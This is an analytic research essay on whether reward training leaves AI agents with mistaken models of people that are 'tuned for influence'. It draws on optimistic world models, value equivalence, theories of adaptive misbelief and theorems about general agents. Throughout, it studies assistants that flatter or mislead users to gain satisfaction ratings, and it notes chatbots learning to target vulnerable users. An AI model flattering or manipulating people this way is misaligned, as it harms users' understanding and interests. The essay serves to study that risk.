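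$$\log \mathbb{E}_p[R(\tau)] = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log R(\tau)+\log p(\tau)-\log q(\tau)\big]$$

The inequality is Jensen's: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the shared objective in simplified form. The policy can raise it by choosing more rewarding actions, and the model can raise it by changing $q$. For a given policy, the two sides are equal when $p(\tau)R(\tau)/q(\tau)$ is the same for every trajectory, which gives

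$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'}p(\tau')R(\tau')}$$

The best model therefore weights each trajectory's true probability by its return. Eysenbach and colleagues prove this for a tighter bound than the one they use in training, but the simpler training bound also favours high-value states.

Suppose a person accepts an offer with probability 0.2 and otherwise refuses it. Acceptance gives a return of 10 and refusal gives a return of 1, so the true expected return is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The best model predicts acceptance with probability 2/2.8, or about 0.71, even though the person will probably refuse.

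If the agent used that model without correction, it would expect a return of 7.4. The shared objective prevents this by correcting the reward with the term $\log p - \log q$. Acceptance is 0.28 times as likely in reality as in the model, so its return of 10 counts as 2.8. Refusal is 2.8 times as likely, so its return of 1 also counts as 2.8. The table compares three models of the same person, with the corrected scores converted back from logarithms.

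| Predicted chance of acceptance | Expected return, uncorrected | Expected return, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the truth) | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.71 (the best model) | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The inequality guarantees that no model's corrected estimate exceeds the true 2.8. The optimistic model scores best because its corrected estimate is closest to that value. The accurate model scores worse because averaging logarithms lowers the estimate when the two returns differ.

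An agent that uses the correction can hold a false belief about the person and still choose well. Suppose it can either make the offer or take another action with a guaranteed return of 5. With the correction, it values the offer at 2.8 and rightly takes the other action, but without the correction it values the offer at 7.4 and makes it.

The agent doesn't know the real probabilities, so it must estimate the correction. Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's, and convert its output into an estimate of $p/q$. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is as good as possible. An agent that misjudged how realistic its predictions of people were could overestimate its returns.

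The size of the bias depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. If engineers added 90 to both returns, making them 100 and 91, the best model would predict acceptance with probability 0.22, close to the true probability. In theory, the bias also can't add responses that a person would never give, because a trajectory with a true probability of zero still gets a predicted probability of zero.

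The optimistic model still predicts fairly accurately whether people were misled. If satisfied users in the running example yield a return of 10 and dissatisfied users a return of 1, the model predicts that honesty satisfies 94% of users and flattery 99%, when the true figures are 60% and 90%. But it predicts that 11% of flattered users end up informed, close to the true 10%. This is because the formula changes the relative probabilities of outcomes with different returns but not of outcomes with the same return. An ideal model of this kind would be wrong about how much people like its answers but roughly right about how those answers affect their beliefs, which is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis.

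### What optimism does for exploration

In a maze where rewards are rare, an agent may wander for a long time before it finds anything to learn from. Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method in a 10-by-10 maze that replaced half of the agent's moves with random ones. In their optimistic model of the maze, the random moves tended to lead towards the goal. An agent that practised in this model solved the maze faster than one that practised in a perfect model. The researchers computed the optimistic model from the maze's true probabilities and the learned values, so the difference did not come from errors in estimating those probabilities.

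They also reused the optimistic model for three new goals in the same maze. The model did not slow learning on two of them, and on the third, only the agent using it succeeded. A bias learned for one goal need not harm an agent pursuing another, at least when the goals call for similar behaviour.

For larger robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues kept the optimistic model but dropped the correction from the policy's reward. The correction had discouraged the agent from going where its model was wrong, and the agent often most needs to explore those places. Without the correction, the method no longer guarantees a lower bound on the true return. This version roughly matched a leading method that uses a maximum-likelihood model on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. In one simulated task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's gripper before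 the gripper touched it. The simulator was deterministic, so an ideal model would not have had this bias. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute the bias to the network's limited capacity, which made deterministic outcomes look random and so allowed the model to be optimistic about them. A model of people would also have limited capacity, and might similarly predict cooperation that never occurs.

An older argument for optimism comes from control theory. An agent that fits its model by maximum likelihood and then acts on it can get stuck with a poor policy, because the model becomes accurate about the policy the agent follows but may stay wrong about alternatives, such as the honest answers that a flattering assistant seldom tries. To counteract this, *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss to DreamerV3 that raises the predicted probability of imagined transitions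 leading to better results than expected. The mean score on 26 Atari games rose from 97% to 153% of the human level, though two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for nearly all the difference.

A small weight on optimism, 0.0001, worked well across the games, but a weight of 0.1 badly hurt performance on a test task. The theory behind the method requires the optimism to fade as data accumulate, so that the model eventually becomes accurate about the chosen policy. Mete and colleagues kept the weight constant in their main experiments, so their agents had a mild but lasting incentive to expect too much.

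### Which agents use these losses

Value-aware losses are widely used. *EfficientTDMPC* places the whole TD-MPC family in the same value-equivalent group as MuZero, because these agents learn to predict reward and value from states generated by the model. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) applies such a loss to robots that fit parts together. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, which trains one model across hundreds of tasks specified in language. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes UniZero, a descendant of MuZero that predicts reward, value and policy. The insertion system, Newt and UniZero also predict the next encoding, which gives their models a training target besides reward.

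Losses designed to make a model optimistic are rarer. Wei and colleagues describe two others. Discriminator Augmented MBRL (DAM) aims for the same return-weighted model as *Mismatched No More*. Variational Model-Based Policy Optimization (VMBPO) weights outcomes by the exponential of their value, which is far more extreme. In the offer example, it would put the chance of acceptance above 99.9%. A later method, the Aligned Latent Model, also trains model and policy together, but Wei and colleagues judge that its model is probably less tied to the task, and its value estimates tend to be too low. Decision-aware learning therefore produces optimism only under particular objectives.

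Planning can make estimates too optimistic even when the loss does not. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) explains that planners in the TD-MPC family search for the actions with the highest estimated return, which tends to pick out overestimates. In the car-racing experiment, Lindenberg and Chitta found that both the diffusion model and a deterministic one assigned higher values to imagined states than to the real states the agent then reached.

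The variance term may matter more for agents built on language models. Voelcker and colleagues point out that a pre-trained language model is naturally random, because its users sample from its predictions. If engineers trained one to simulate people's replies using the uncorrected sampled loss, the loss would favour replies that differ less in value than real people's do.

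## When is a mistaken belief about a person tuned for influence?

A model of a person is *tuned for influence* when it is accurate mainly about how different actions change reward through that person, and its errors are mostly about other facts. The hypothesis about reward-trained agents concerns this kind of error. Most mistaken beliefs about users don't help an assistant influence anyone. For example, a sampled value loss can teach an assistant to expect every answer to satisfy everybody, which leaves it unable to tell which answers please people most.

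### Measuring the pattern

For any test function $f$, such as "satisfied" or "informed", the effect of flattering a user instead of answering honestly is

$$\Delta_f = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{flattery}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{honesty}]$$

A tuned model gets this effect right for the reward but wrong for facts that the reward ignores. The table shows the measure for five models of the one-answer conversation, using the same invented probabilities as before.

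| Model | Effect of flattery on satisfaction | Effect of flattery on being informed |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | +0.30 | −0.80 |
| Tuned for influence | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Coarse | +0.15 | −0.40 |
| Randomly wrong | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Accurate, used to manipulate | +0.30 | −0.80 |

The tuned model predicts that flattery leaves slightly more people informed, when it actually leaves far fewer. The coarse model treats half of all flattering answers as honest, so it underestimates both effects by half. The randomly wrong model is off by 0.2 in both columns, and its errors would change if engineers retrained it on fresh data. The accurate model has no errors, so if an agent uses it to flatter people, the fault lies in the reward and the policy.

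The tuned model and the accurate one both predict that flattery raises satisfaction by 0.3, so the agent makes the same choice with either. Nobody could tell which model it uses by watching it pursue its usual reward.

Every model is wrong about many facts, such as users' shoe sizes, so the test needs a list of facts that matter to the person, for example what they understand, what they want and how they fare afterwards. A model trained only to predict can also get some of these facts wrong, so the reward-trained model should be compared with one of the same size, trained on the same data with only a prediction loss. Only the extra error in the reward-trained model is evidence of tuning. Engineers can also test whether the reward caused the errors by rewarding the agent for informing people, which should change the errors if it did.

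### A salesman and a clinician

Suppose a salesman on commission sincerely overrates his product. He predicts well which pitch will make a customer buy, and he wrongly expects most customers to be glad of the purchase a year later. His errors fit the pattern of beliefs tuned for influence, but the commission may not have caused them. He might have believed the manufacturer's brochure, in which case he would be just as wrong on a fixed salary.

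Financial advice is a real example. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared Canadian advisers' own portfolios with their clients' and found that the advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their net returns were −3% a year, similar to their clients', and they kept investing this way after leaving the industry. Some economists had suspected instead that advisers who receive payments from mutual funds knowingly steer clients towards expensive ones, as Tuck School of Business' *Does Financial Advice Cost More Than It Should?* explains.

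So the advisers were apparently sincere, and their mistaken beliefs benefited the people who paid them. But the industry might have hired people who already held those beliefs, or advisers might have learned them through earning commissions. The criterion is met only if they learned them that way, which comparing portfolios can't establish. The study also measured beliefs about investments, which bear on clients only indirectly.

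A clinician who knows only what makes patients comply can predict that a blunt warning will get a patient to take the tablets, but has no opinion on whether the patient understands the side effects. Unlike the salesman's model of his customers, the clinician's model of the patient contains no false belief and is tuned for influence only by what it leaves out. If the hospital began to require informed consent, the clinician would know to ask whether the patient understood, whereas the salesman would confidently give a wrong answer if asked whether his customers were better off.

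Selective knowledge of this sort is common and often harmless. In *On What It Means to Know Someone*, Gill and Swann (2004) call it *pragmatic accuracy*, accuracy that helps people achieve their goals in a particular relationship. One of their studies examined how far group members agreed about a fellow member's behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and found that groups achieve this kind of accuracy. Tuning becomes worrying when the goal conflicts with the other person's interests, or when false beliefs replace the missing knowledge.

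### The argument and its premises

The case for expecting tuned models runs as follows:

1. The agent's reward depends on how a person responds.
2. The reward shapes the agent's world model.
3. The model lacks the capacity or the data to represent everything about the person.
4. The reward leaves out what the person understands and what is good for them.
5. So the model's errors gather in the person's understanding and interests.

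The argument clearly does not apply to some agents. For example, an agent that writes software and earns reward when automatic tests pass has little need to model anyone. But if an assistant earns reward from its users' ratings, that reward clearly depends on how people respond.

One objection to the claim that reward shapes a model's beliefs is that a sensible designer would keep the two separate. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, explains why this is appealing in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019). A learner that predicts can always correct itself by moving its prediction towards what it observed. A learner that acts sees only the result of the action it took, so it doesn't know whether another action would have done better. Demski conjectures that agents therefore have to learn to predict first, then use those predictions to judge their actions. He grants that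 policy-gradient methods, which strengthen whatever actions preceded reward, partly avoid this requirement, but their learning is much noisier and relies on the assumption that similar situations keep recurring.

That division suggests a layer of beliefs that reward cannot change. Demski's warning about leaving this layer unprotected comes from an early form of machine learning in which small rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. A false belief about a person could similarly get credit by accompanying successful actions without helping to produce them.

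But Demski finds full protection impractical. An agent must decide which things are important enough to predict and how much computation to spend on them, and those decisions depend on its goals. A chatbot has no protected layer, because the same weights hold its predictions and its policy.

Training on reward can also lead an agent to make its beliefs come true. In an earlier post, *Partial Agency*, Demski observes that when a belief and the world disagree, training on prediction normally changes the belief. If a network's answer to one question made a later question easier, ordinary supervised learning would give the earlier answer no credit for the later gain, but reinforcement learning tracks such gains over time. An agent trained by reinforcement could thus talk a customer into wanting an upgrade and then correctly predict that the customer wants one. Its model might still be wrong about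 what the customer would have wanted if left alone, which is why the criterion compares effects across actions. Commenting on the post, Wei Dai objected that a capable enough network might learn to tamper with its targets even under supervised training, so prediction loss does not rule out influence.

**Capacity or data is limited.** *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that a real agent is part of the world it models, so its model has to fit inside that world and can't include every detail. But a large network may have enough room to represent whether a user was misled. It may have learned a lot about misunderstandings from text, and reward training may stop long before erasing that knowledge.

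Spare capacity weakens the argument when applied to large pre-trained models. It weakens the argument less for a small model trained to copy a large one's rewarded behaviour, because the small model needs only what that behaviour requires. Spare capacity also doesn't make up for missing data, such as data about honest answers when an assistant almost always flatters.

**The reward leaves out the person's interests.** Designers can reward more than satisfaction. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that human raters can reward truthful answers, and later complaints can lower the return of an assistant that misleads people. If the reward closely tracked the person's welfare, this premise would be false and the argument would fail.

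Such a reward would have to reflect the harm, though, and many harms go unnoticed. A user who takes bad advice about a pension may discover the mistake in thirty years or never, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will approve of the answer. The premise holds for only some facts about a person, so tuning should be strongest where people can't easily notice mistakes.

The largest gap in the argument is the claim that errors gather in the model's beliefs about what people understand. Value equivalence permits false beliefs of this kind but never requires them. As Grimm and colleagues observe, a designer can choose among equivalent models by another standard, such as how simple they are to represent or learn. Simplicity tends to favour omission, because a model that ignores whether users are informed has fewer outcomes to represent than one that gets it wrong.

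A false belief can still arise through faulty generalisation. Suppose the assistant first learned from honest conversations that five in six satisfied users, and all dissatisfied ones, are informed. Reward training then teaches it that flattery satisfies 90% of users. If it applies the old proportions to flattered users, it will predict that 85% of them end up informed (0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1), when the true figure is 10%. Its value estimates are exactly right, so a value loss won't correct this prediction.

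The premises therefore support only the conclusion that reward training leaves errors about people's understanding in place unless something else corrects them. Whether a model makes these errors, and whether they are gaps or false beliefs, depends on what it had already learned and how it generalises.

### Could a false belief help the agent?

A stronger version of the hypothesis is that reward favours false beliefs because they are useful. Evolutionary theorists have debated the same possibility in people. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett define a *misbelief* as a belief that is not correct in every particular, and ask whether evolution ever selected misbeliefs for their usefulness. To count as selected in this way, a misbelief must be systematically useful and more than a cautious rule of action. The benefit must also come from the misbelief itself, not from some other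 useful feature that produces it as a side effect.

A car mirror that makes objects look farther away fails the last condition because the driver benefits from the wider view, and the distortion is only a side effect. Most errors that value equivalence permits fail it for the same reason. An agent may gain by saving capacity, but a false belief that users are informed doesn't increase its reward, because the true belief would lead to the same choices.

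Cases where one error does more harm than another look more promising. According to *error management theory*, evolution favours whichever mistake does less harm. Its proponents use it to explain why men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest and why people overestimate the aggressive intentions of others. McKay and Dennett reply that a cautious policy can avoid the worse mistake without any false belief. For example, people look before crossing an empty road without having to believe that a car is coming.

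The reply also applies to artificial agents. If making an offer reduces an agent's reward by 1 and acceptance adds 20, making the offer raises its expected reward whenever the chance of acceptance exceeds 5%. An agent that pesters people who have a 10% chance of accepting may look as though it overestimates their interest, even though its estimate is correct. Optimistic bias is a better candidate for a useful mistaken belief, since it can help an agent explore, but it leaves beliefs about people's understanding fairly accurate.

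The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a more direct link to influence. If people can detect liars, then a deceiver who believes the lie shows fewer signs of deception, so selection might favour self-deception. Critics answer that deceivers who believe their own lies about where food is can't find it themselves, and that an accurate model gives a manipulator more information to use.

McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory and described a preliminary result against it. McKay, Novello and Taylor had strangers meet briefly and then play games of trust with one another. Each player could double the stakes in one game. Players were less likely to do so with someone who scored high on a test of self-deception, which suggests that high scorers seemed less trustworthy. For an artificial agent, the theory would matter mainly if its overseers could read its beliefs and penalise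 the deceptions they found there.

McKay and Dennett conclude that only *positive illusions* meet their conditions, and some of these are about other people. In one study, 95% of participants rated their partner above the average partner on intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. In another, 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child, and parents with rosier views were more satisfied with parenthood. These beliefs may help keep families together, but they work by changing the believer's own conduct, whereas an influence-tuned belief has to help the agent change someone else's conduct.

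Whether misbelief can be adaptive remains disputed even for humans. Replying to commentators in *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett report that some doubted there was any convincing evidence of adaptive misbelief, while others thought it obvious and widespread.

### Does such a model have beliefs?

A signal that is always wrong in the same way may not mislead anyone. McKay and Dennett cite experiments in which people wore lenses that inverted or distorted what they saw. They blundered about at first, but within days they had adjusted and could act effectively. A network could adjust in the same way. An internal state might once have meant "this user is informed", but the rest of the network has come to use it as a sign that the user is pleased. Engineers might then find the state active for misled users. Whether the agent has a false belief about those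 users depends on what gives the state its meaning.

*Success semantics* ties the meaning of a belief to the success of the actions it produces. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in his half of *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore. A chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences can be said to believe that such caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and that condition is what the chicken believes.

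Suppose an internal state prompts the assistant to flatter. Under its present reward, flattery succeeds if and only if the user ends up satisfied, so by Ramsey's rule the state means "flattery will satisfy this user", which is true nine times out of ten. Whether the user is informed doesn't affect success, so it isn't part of what the state means. Awkwardly, the rule implies that an agent that only ever pursued satisfaction could be ignorant of people's understanding but never mistaken about it.

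J. T. Whyte's later version allows beliefs to be false. As *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) explains it, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the resulting action would fulfil *any* desire the believer combined with it. Rewarding the agent only for informing people, with its world model frozen, would give it a new desire to combine with its existing beliefs. If the agent still flatters users when its success depends on informing them, its belief is false. An agent whose model omits the matter has no belief about it.

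Whyte's version also has serious problems. An action usually depends on many beliefs, so its success does not reveal the content of any single one. Defenders answer that the same belief helps to guide many actions, and that comparing those actions can isolate its contribution. A second problem is that an action can fail even when all the relevant beliefs are true. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. Whyte answers that the person also believes, falsely, that nothing stands in the way. Nanay replies that people can act without being sure of success, so they don't need such a belief. And if the belief just means that "whatever else success requires" is in place, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

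Nanay keeps success semantics only for the simple states that directly guide an action, which he doesn't count as beliefs. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that this revision and a rival one also fail. Ramsey himself set aside beliefs that people express in words. The theory therefore suits the hidden states of a game-playing agent or a robot better than a chatbot's statements.

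For language models, some philosophers look to training history instead. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that what counts as success for a model's behaviour depends on the processes that stabilised it, such as next-token prediction and, in many models, training against a *reward model*, a separate network that stands in for human raters. *Are language models rational?* similarly argues that a model trained only to predict text may have internal states that represent things without aiming at truth. If fine-tuning then selects states because they contribute to truthful answers, truth becomes the standard for judging them. By the same reasoning, a state that training selected purely because it helped to please raters would be judged by whether it pleases them.

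Yet pleasing people may require knowing the truth about them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that a system with a goal other than truth may still track truth to achieve it. If later complaints reduced an assistant's reward, it would benefit from representing who had been misled. That representation could count as a belief if it was accurate enough and guided what the assistant wrote.

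## Do more capable agents need accurate models of people?

The strongest theoretical argument against lasting distortion is that a model of people tuned for influence serves an agent well only while the agent's goal stays the same. The more goals an agent pursues, the more of its false beliefs will hinder it, so one might expect general agents to model people accurately, whatever loss they were trained on.

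Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at goals that take many steps, anyone who can query its policy can estimate the environment's transition probabilities to within a known error. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training, so it would cover an agent that learned from reward alone.

### The theorem

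A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state next or eventually, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals. A goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer, and a good robot picks whichever is more likely to work. The *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

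The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy involves no randomness. If its failure rate is at most $\delta$ on all goals up to depth $n$, the estimate $\hat P$ recovered from its policy satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

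where $P$ is the true probability that a given state follows a given action. The error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or masters deeper goals. Goals play much the same part here as test functions do in value equivalence, where enough of them leave only the true model.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

To see how the extraction works, suppose a new user with the same question arrives after every answer. In the running example, flattery leaves 80% of users satisfied but misled. An examiner gives the agent an either-or goal that involves flattering ten users. The agent succeeds if it starts with action A and at most $k$ of them end up satisfied but misled, or if it starts with action B and more than $k$ do. The agent can't affect the count in any other way, so its first action shows which result it treats as more likely.

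The examiner repeats the question for each $k$ from 0 upwards. At $k=7$, the chance of "at most 7" is 0.32, so a perfect agent chooses B. At $k=8$, the chance of "at most 8" is 0.62, so the agent switches to A. The examiner divides 8 by 10 and estimates the probability as 0.8. This exactly matches the true value only by luck, because the switch only marks the median count. More users would give a finer estimate. The bound includes the failure rate because an imperfect agent may switch too early or too late when the two options are almost equally likely.

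An agent that believed flattery never misleads anyone would bet that none of the ten would be misled. The true chance that none would be is about one in ten million, so an agent with a low failure rate on these goals can't act on this belief. It could still flatter people whenever its goal was to satisfy them.

Each user adds two subgoals (flattering the user and getting a particular outcome), and the first action adds one, so a goal involving ten users has depth 21. At a failure rate of 0.1, for a response with a true probability of 0.5, the theorem allows an error of up to 0.33 if the agent is competent only up to depth 6, and up to 0.105 if it is competent up to depth 51.

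An agent can perform well without an accurate model of rare responses. For a response that 2% of people give, the allowed error at depth 51 is 0.030, which exceeds the response's actual probability, so the agent may treat the response as impossible. Depth 51 corresponds to 25 users, and the chance that none of them gives the response is 60%. A perfect agent would therefore bet on "none", as would an agent that thought the response never happened. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 could keep making that bet for up to 36 users.

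A different goal could expose the error, if someone thought to set it. If the agent had to bring about either the 2% response or a one-in-a-thousand event, an agent that thought the response impossible would choose the event and nearly always fail. Small minorities can matter a great deal because a few users may suffer most of the harm. Chatbots trained on user feedback, for example, have learned to target a vulnerable 2% of users.

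### Experiments on imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues also tried the extraction on agents that break the theorem's main assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned a model of it from 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used the model to plan. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them.

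A simplified version of the algorithm still worked. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 200 or more reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced, because further questioning can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have.

These agents already had explicit models, so the experiment tests the extraction and does not show that pursuing many goals creates an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues' simulated arm provides better evidence for that claim, because they trained its agents without a model. When they varied the size of the agents' networks, the agents that earned more reward had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. But the arm's goals all share the same physics, so the earlier caution about applying its results to people still holds.

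### When an agent looks only one step ahead

The guarantee does not hold for *myopic* agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic policy puts no bounds on any single transition probability. Such an agent only has to identify the action most likely to work. An assistant that flatters a user to satisfy them might estimate that flattery works 90% of the time or 5%, provided it estimates that honesty works no better.

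Still, a myopic agent with several goals must get some comparisons right. If it can also inform users on request, it must choose honesty when that is the goal, so it can't act on the belief that flattery informs more people. The tuned model described earlier makes that mistake. Being good at both goals would correct the predicted direction of flattery's effect, but might leave the predicted size badly wrong. An assistant that developers score one reply at a time, and only for satisfaction, gets neither correction.

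### People break the assumptions

People's responses also change over time. A user who has heard nine flattering answers may react differently to the tenth, which breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities. Engineers could restore that assumption by including the whole conversation in the state, but then no state would ever recur, and the extraction depends on returning to the same state many times. Similarly, if a user catches the assistant in a lie and never trusts it again, the agent can't get back to the state in which the user trusted it.

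Bringing in a new user for each trial, as in the example, avoids both problems. But the recovered probability then describes a population of similar users, so an agent could get it right and still be wrong about any particular person.

Full observation is the most important assumption for this subject, because an agent can't see what people believe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows random policies if the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two options and reveal nothing. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

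The result holds because the goals refer to the true states, so an assistant would have to bet on how many users are really misled, even if it never finds out. Only this first action requires knowledge. The agent can then act at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually visit every state it needs. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the theorem false. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

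Goals of that kind are the realistic ones for an assistant whose reward depends on what users type or click. The extended theorem would constrain the assistant's beliefs about users' misunderstandings only if its trainers could find out who was misled, for instance by testing users' knowledge afterwards, and made success depend on what they found.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. This version needs only a low average failure rate, and the agent bets on future observations. A single even bet shows only which side of one half a probability lies on, so an agent that bets on a flattered user being satisfied might put the chance at 0.6 or at 0.9. To recover the number, the examiner asks the agent to choose between the user's response and lotteries with different known chances of winning. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and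 an average failure rate $\bar\delta$, the mean squared error is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

Ten lotteries and a failure rate of 1% give a typical error of at most 0.15.

Nayebi also proves that an agent must remember differences between situations to do well on goals that depend on them. Suppose two users both end a conversation by typing "thanks", but one was misled earlier and has an 80% chance of coming back to complain, while the other has a 20% chance. If the agent's memory is the same for both, its average failure rate on bets about whether each will complain is at least 0.375. If no goal depends on complaints, or on anything else that differs between the two users, the agent can forget which one was misled and do just as well. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals".

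Even perfect transition probabilities leave part of an agent's influence unknown. They give the average effect of an action, but Nayebi shows that they don't generally determine what would have happened to the same person under a different action. In the running example, flattery satisfies 90% of users and honesty satisfies 60%. Between 30% and 40% of users would therefore be satisfied by flattery but not by honesty, and even perfect competence at these goals wouldn't determine the exact share.

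### Competence in pieces

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that a single failure rate for all goals is the wrong measure, because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They prove that if an agent's policy is deterministic, suboptimal and depends only on the current state and goal, its failure rate will exceed any level below 1 once the goals are deep enough. The proof takes a goal that the agent sometimes fails and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly. An agent that is 95% as likely as the best possible agent to succeed on one attempt is less than half as likely to succeed on 14 in a row.

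This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which concerns goals of a fixed depth. But that theorem promises greater accuracy only for deeper goals, where an imperfect agent will eventually miss whatever standard is set. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. Their goals make the agent choose between exactly $r$ and exactly $r+1$ occurrences of an outcome in $m$ trials. If its choices are consistent with a failure rate $\delta$ below one half, then for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1

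$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

For a response with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 25 trials, this allows an error of 0.055, about half the error the earlier bound allows. For the 2% response it allows an error of 0.026, which is more than the response's probability, so even a certified agent may treat that response as impossible. The second term also doesn't shrink with more trials.

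The certificate has a practical drawback for models of people because the examiner needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent's choices. To certify an assistant's beliefs about misled users, for example, the examiner must already know how often users are misled.

Few transitions passed in simulations. Lu and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states. Of the transitions they tested, 29.2% passed at a failure rate of 0.1 and a horizon of 100, but only 7.3% passed at a failure rate of 0.01. They then built a maze with 625 states, with a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it behaved erratically on the way to the pen and paper and often got stuck in loops.

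An assistant could have the same uneven profile, with accurate beliefs about what satisfies people and poor ones about what they understand. Failing certification wouldn't prove that its beliefs were false, because it might have planned badly. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An assistant that flatters users when asked to inform them would be competent if flattery informed people, but its behaviour doesn't show that it believes this.

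A capable agent may even do better with a model that covers less. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent that can carry out a set of instructions must have a partial world model, covering the actions those instructions involve. In their tests on tabletop robot tasks, using a language model to make predictions only for relevant actions led to higher rewards than using one as a full world model, because the planner had fewer possibilities to search. An agent that does many jobs for people might likewise never need to predict what they understand.

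### Information in a policy and beliefs in an agent

Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one. An engineer who knew all the transition probabilities could work out the best action for every goal and store the answers in a table. An examiner could recover the probabilities from the table, although the table doesn't predict anything. Conversely, an agent can have an accurate model but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it.

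To learn what an agent believes, the examiner must instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is true. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm then recovers the agent's model with the same error bound. If an assistant bet that none of ten flattered users would be misled, the examiner could infer that it believes flattery never misleads and compare that belief with the true rate of 80%. This works only if the agent tries to achieve the goals the examiner sets, such as winning this bet. If an assistant pursues only its users' satisfaction, the examiner could not tell from its choices whether it thinks the users are misled.

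## What have game-playing agents and robots learned in practice?

Learning to achieve many goals would push an agent towards an accurate model of people, but most agents learn a single task. Experiments with these agents show what a model gets right when it is trained on one reward. Few of these experiments involve people, and even fewer check what the agent represents about a person separately from how much reward it earns.

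### How accurate is MuZero's model?

MuZero, which learns its model from reward, value and policy targets alone, is the closest well-studied case to pure reward training. He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each network at several points in training. Actions in these versions of the tasks have certain outcomes, so the researchers could run any sequence of actions in the true environment and compare the result with the model's prediction. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the value prediction error is

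$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_k-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_k\Big|$$

where $r_k$ is the reward the environment gives at step $k$ and $\hat r_k$ is the reward the model predicts. These rewards are among the model's own training targets, so the test does not show whether the model represents anything else correctly.

The researchers first tested the models on the policy that had gathered the training data. The error was close to zero over short sequences but grew as they lengthened to ten actions on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five on Breakout, although training had covered sequences of those lengths. The models were therefore not value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

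To see what happens further from that behaviour, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions on Cart Pole, and of four on the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to take it. On all three tasks, the error was larger for less likely sequences. The trend seemed to strengthen with training, perhaps because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

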